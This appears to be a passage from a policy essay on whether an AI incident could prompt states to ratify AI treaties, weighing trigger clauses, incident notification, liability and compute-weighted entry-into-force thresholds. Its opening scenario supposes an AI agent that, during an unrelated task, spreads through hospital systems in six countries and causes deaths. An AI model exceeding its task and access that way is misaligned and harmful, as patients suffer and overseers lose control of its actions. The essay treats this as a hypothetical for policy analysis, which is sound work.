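Suppose an AI agent, while working on an unrelated task, spreads through hospital computer systems in six countries. Two hundred hospitals close their emergency departments for a week, and patients die. The developer finds the agent's records within three days and publishes them.

This incident would easily meet the first two premises. Whether it meets the third depends on the treaty. A limit on training computation doesn't govern which networks an agent may enter, so it could have prevented the attack only if the model was above the limit. In that case, supporters could argue that nobody would have been allowed to build it.

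Whether the incident led to ratification would also depend on where the hospitals were. Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Britain could together bring the Council of Europe convention into force by ratifying it, but EU law would stop France and Germany from ratifying separately. In either case, governments would probably tighten their own rules on AI agents first. They might also agree on a short notification treaty, because its duties would be light and the need for it would be obvious.

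In the second case, a new virus kills 100,000 people. Investigators find signs that somebody altered it in a laboratory and identify a suspect who had used several AI models to research virology. Much of the information he got from them is also in textbooks, and nobody can establish whether he would have failed without the models.

Governments would disagree about whether AI had contributed to the disaster. Those with large AI companies would say that the link was unproven, and they might be right. Governments could tighten controls on laboratories and on the sale of synthetic DNA without resolving that disagreement, so they would probably focus on those controls.

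Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of a randomised trial to test whether AI helps people without expertise to make biological weapons. One group would work with AI and the other without it, presumably using harmless substitutes. If the group with AI did much better, that would show that AI raises the risk in general, though not that it caused this epidemic. The result would be most useful if researchers had it before the epidemic, because public attention could easily fade before a trial begun afterwards was finished.

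The third case has no single incident. Over eight years, companies hire fewer and fewer young office workers, and people gradually stop believing recordings of politicians because so many are fake. Economists attribute between a tenth and a half of the missing jobs to AI.

The argument that an incident could bring a treaty into force fails for AI's risks to the labour market, because there is no incident to prompt ratification and the argument's other premises fail too. Scholefield and colleagues leave these risks out of their review because the treaties they discuss don't cover them. Governments can respond with taxes, benefits and training under their own laws, and a country that slowed its companies down might lose business to others. The publication of a scientific assessment could prompt governments to act in the absence of an incident, as one did for mercury, but they would still have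 to write a treaty afterwards.

| | Hospital attack | Epidemic | Gradual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traced to AI | Yes | No | Partly |
| Finished treaty that fits | Poorly | No | No |
| States that matter affected | Depends where | Probably | Yes, slowly |
| Action in time | Possible for a modest treaty | Unlikely | No window |

### Agreeing on duties before the incident

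Governments could improve the odds that an incident brings a treaty into force by finishing the text in advance. Scher and colleagues intend their draft to give leaders something ready when they decide to act. Without pressure to act, governments can agree more easily on a modest text than on a demanding one, so a treaty on warnings and investigations is a more realistic candidate than a limit on AI training.

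States could also ratify a treaty now, with its strictest duties beginning only if a defined event occurs. Suppose that forty states bring such a treaty into force. It requires them to share information from the start. They may keep training very large models unless an expert panel finds that an AI agent has caused more than 100 deaths, in which case they must halt that training for six months.

A treaty with a trigger differs from a dormant treaty because states have already consented to it, so the duty starts automatically when the trigger is met. Under a dormant treaty, each government still has to decide whether to ratify after an incident, and its parliament may have to vote. The notification convention already has a trigger on a small scale, since a state has to send a warning only after an accident. The trigger in the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is a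 finding of unacceptable risk, so nobody has to be harmed first.

The trigger is hard to define. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the reverse problem of when to relax a limit on AI, but his criteria also apply here. A good condition should track the real danger and be easy to verify. These aims often conflict. A count of deaths is fairly easy to check, but it would miss an agent that nearly shut down a power grid. Expert judgement could cover the near miss, but governments could argue about it for months.

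Finke also warns that companies would work to meet any condition for relaxing limits, regardless of its purpose. A trigger for bringing a treaty into force would give them a reason to hide an incident or dispute its cause so that it didn't count. If the United States and China could veto the panel's finding, the disagreement that blocks ratification today would reappear at that stage.

A state could also leave the treaty when the duty became burdensome. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four, so that members could respond if an outside country began building a rival data centre. Only the shorter notice period would let a state that objected to the six-month halt leave before the halt ended. But a government may be less willing to ratify a treaty that is hard to leave.

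### Notification, investigation and liability

A duty to report incidents quickly would address delays like the one in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The treaty could require a company to tell its own government within, say, three days of discovering a breach, and the government to warn any affected country within another day. Scher and colleagues use similarly short deadlines for complaints about compliance. A state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

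These deadlines help only after somebody has noticed the breach, and OpenAI took even longer to notice it than to tell Australia. The treaty would also need to require monitoring agents or keeping records of what they do.

The next step, an investigation, could follow aviation's example. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, ICAO's rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle. People are more willing to talk when the purpose is to learn what went wrong. For AI, a joint team from the developer's country and the victim's country could publish its findings by a fixed date, while the policy window was still open. The team would need access to company secrets and perhaps military ones. Scher and Thiergart describe secure computing methods that might let outsiders test a model without seeing its inner workings, though they doubt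 that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Liability without proof of fault is instead meant to deter racing. In the race model, the loss from a catastrophe deters neither state because it falls equally on both, whereas liability would fall only on the state that deployed the AI. In the earlier example, with π at 50%, making the first state liable for an extra 40 if its AI proved unsafe would raise its threshold for racing from 20 to 60.

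Liability works only if victims can collect compensation. A company that caused an epidemic would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone, and after a worse catastrophe there might be no court to hear the claim. Compulsory insurance or a state guarantee, like the one in the nuclear compensation convention, would help with medium-sized disasters. The families in the epidemic example would probably get nothing, because they could not prove that AI caused their losses. Because states ratify liability treaties slowly, governments might do better to start with national laws.

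### A threshold weighted by computing power

An AI treaty could require the states that ratify it to have a minimum share of the world's computing power before it enters into force, much as the nuclear compensation convention requires a minimum reactor capacity. A state with a share s of the world's computing power could then keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it, if the required share were above 1 − s.

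Good figures for national shares of AI computing power are hard to find. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving 10% for all other countries. Their data ended in March 2025 and covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, so the table below is a rough guide.

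| Share of computing power required | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Can it start without either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | No | Only if every other country joins |
| 20% | No | No | No |
| 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 80% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | No |

The United States has a veto at any threshold above 25% of computing power, and China only above 85%. At 20%, neither has a veto, but at least one of them has to join. China could reach 20% if countries with half of the computing power outside China and the United States also joined, while the United States could reach it alone if the treaty didn't also require a minimum number of states.

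The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the United States had 60% of the computing power, China 25% and all other countries 15%, two answers in the table would change. China would gain a veto at the 80% threshold, and at the 10% threshold the treaty could enter into force without either power if countries with two thirds of the remaining computing power joined.

A threshold of 50% would let the treaty bind the United States while leaving China out, and the US Senate would be unlikely to approve that. If the treaty is meant to restrain both countries, negotiators could set the threshold at 90% or name the two as states that must ratify. Naming them is clearer and requires no measurement. Either way, an incident would have to persuade both governments to ratify, which is much harder than persuading one. A notification treaty could use a low threshold or a count of states, because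 it would be useful even with only a few members.

Computing power is also harder to count than reactors. Negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts for the United States or for the host country. Each country's share can change quickly. Finke cites an estimate that the fastest-built leading AI data centre took about four months, so a country could gain or lose a veto while parliaments were still debating the treaty.

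If negotiators required states to declare all their chips before the treaty could enter into force, they would repeat the mistake that held up the hazardous cargo convention. They could instead include in the treaty an agreed table of each state's share of chips on a fixed date, much as the Kyoto Protocol used emissions from 1990. The table would soon be out of date, but everyone would know which states had to ratify.

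### Staged incidents, outdated texts and waiting for a disaster

If incidents can lead states to ratify treaties, someone may be tempted to stage an incident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how researchers could create controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings. Such a demonstration is reasonable if the researchers disclose what they did. For example, a company could let its agent attack a copy of a hospital network while government observers watch. A secret demonstration that people mistook for a real attack would be dangerous even if nobody was hurt, and once exposed, it would make the next real warning easier to dismiss.

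A treaty with a trigger would add a more hostile motive, because a state that was behind could cause or fake an incident to halt its rival's work. The danger is greater under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let members sabotage or bomb a facility as a last resort if they had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence. The council would review each such action, but in an emergency the review might come after the attack. This is another reason to investigate jointly before taking any severe measure.

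A dormant AI treaty will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, after three years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as ones that need 27 times as much computation today. After ten years, the factor would be about 59,000. Such a limit would therefore be almost useless in a treaty that had been dormant as long as the nuclear compensation convention.

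The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change the limits with immediate effect for thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. But the technical body would exist only once the agreement was in force, so nobody could use this power while the agreement was dormant. Governments could solve this by applying the updating rules provisionally from the day they sign, or by writing general duties into the treaty and leaving the numbers to an annex that experts revise every year.

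If governments wait for a disaster before they act, people will already have been harmed. Delay also makes a later agreement harder to enforce, according to Scher and colleagues, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the companies' own leaders already call for urgent legal work. Governments can act without an incident. Four European governments ratified the hazardous cargo convention together, which brought it up to its required number of states, and four of the Council of Europe's members outside the EU could do the same for the AI convention.
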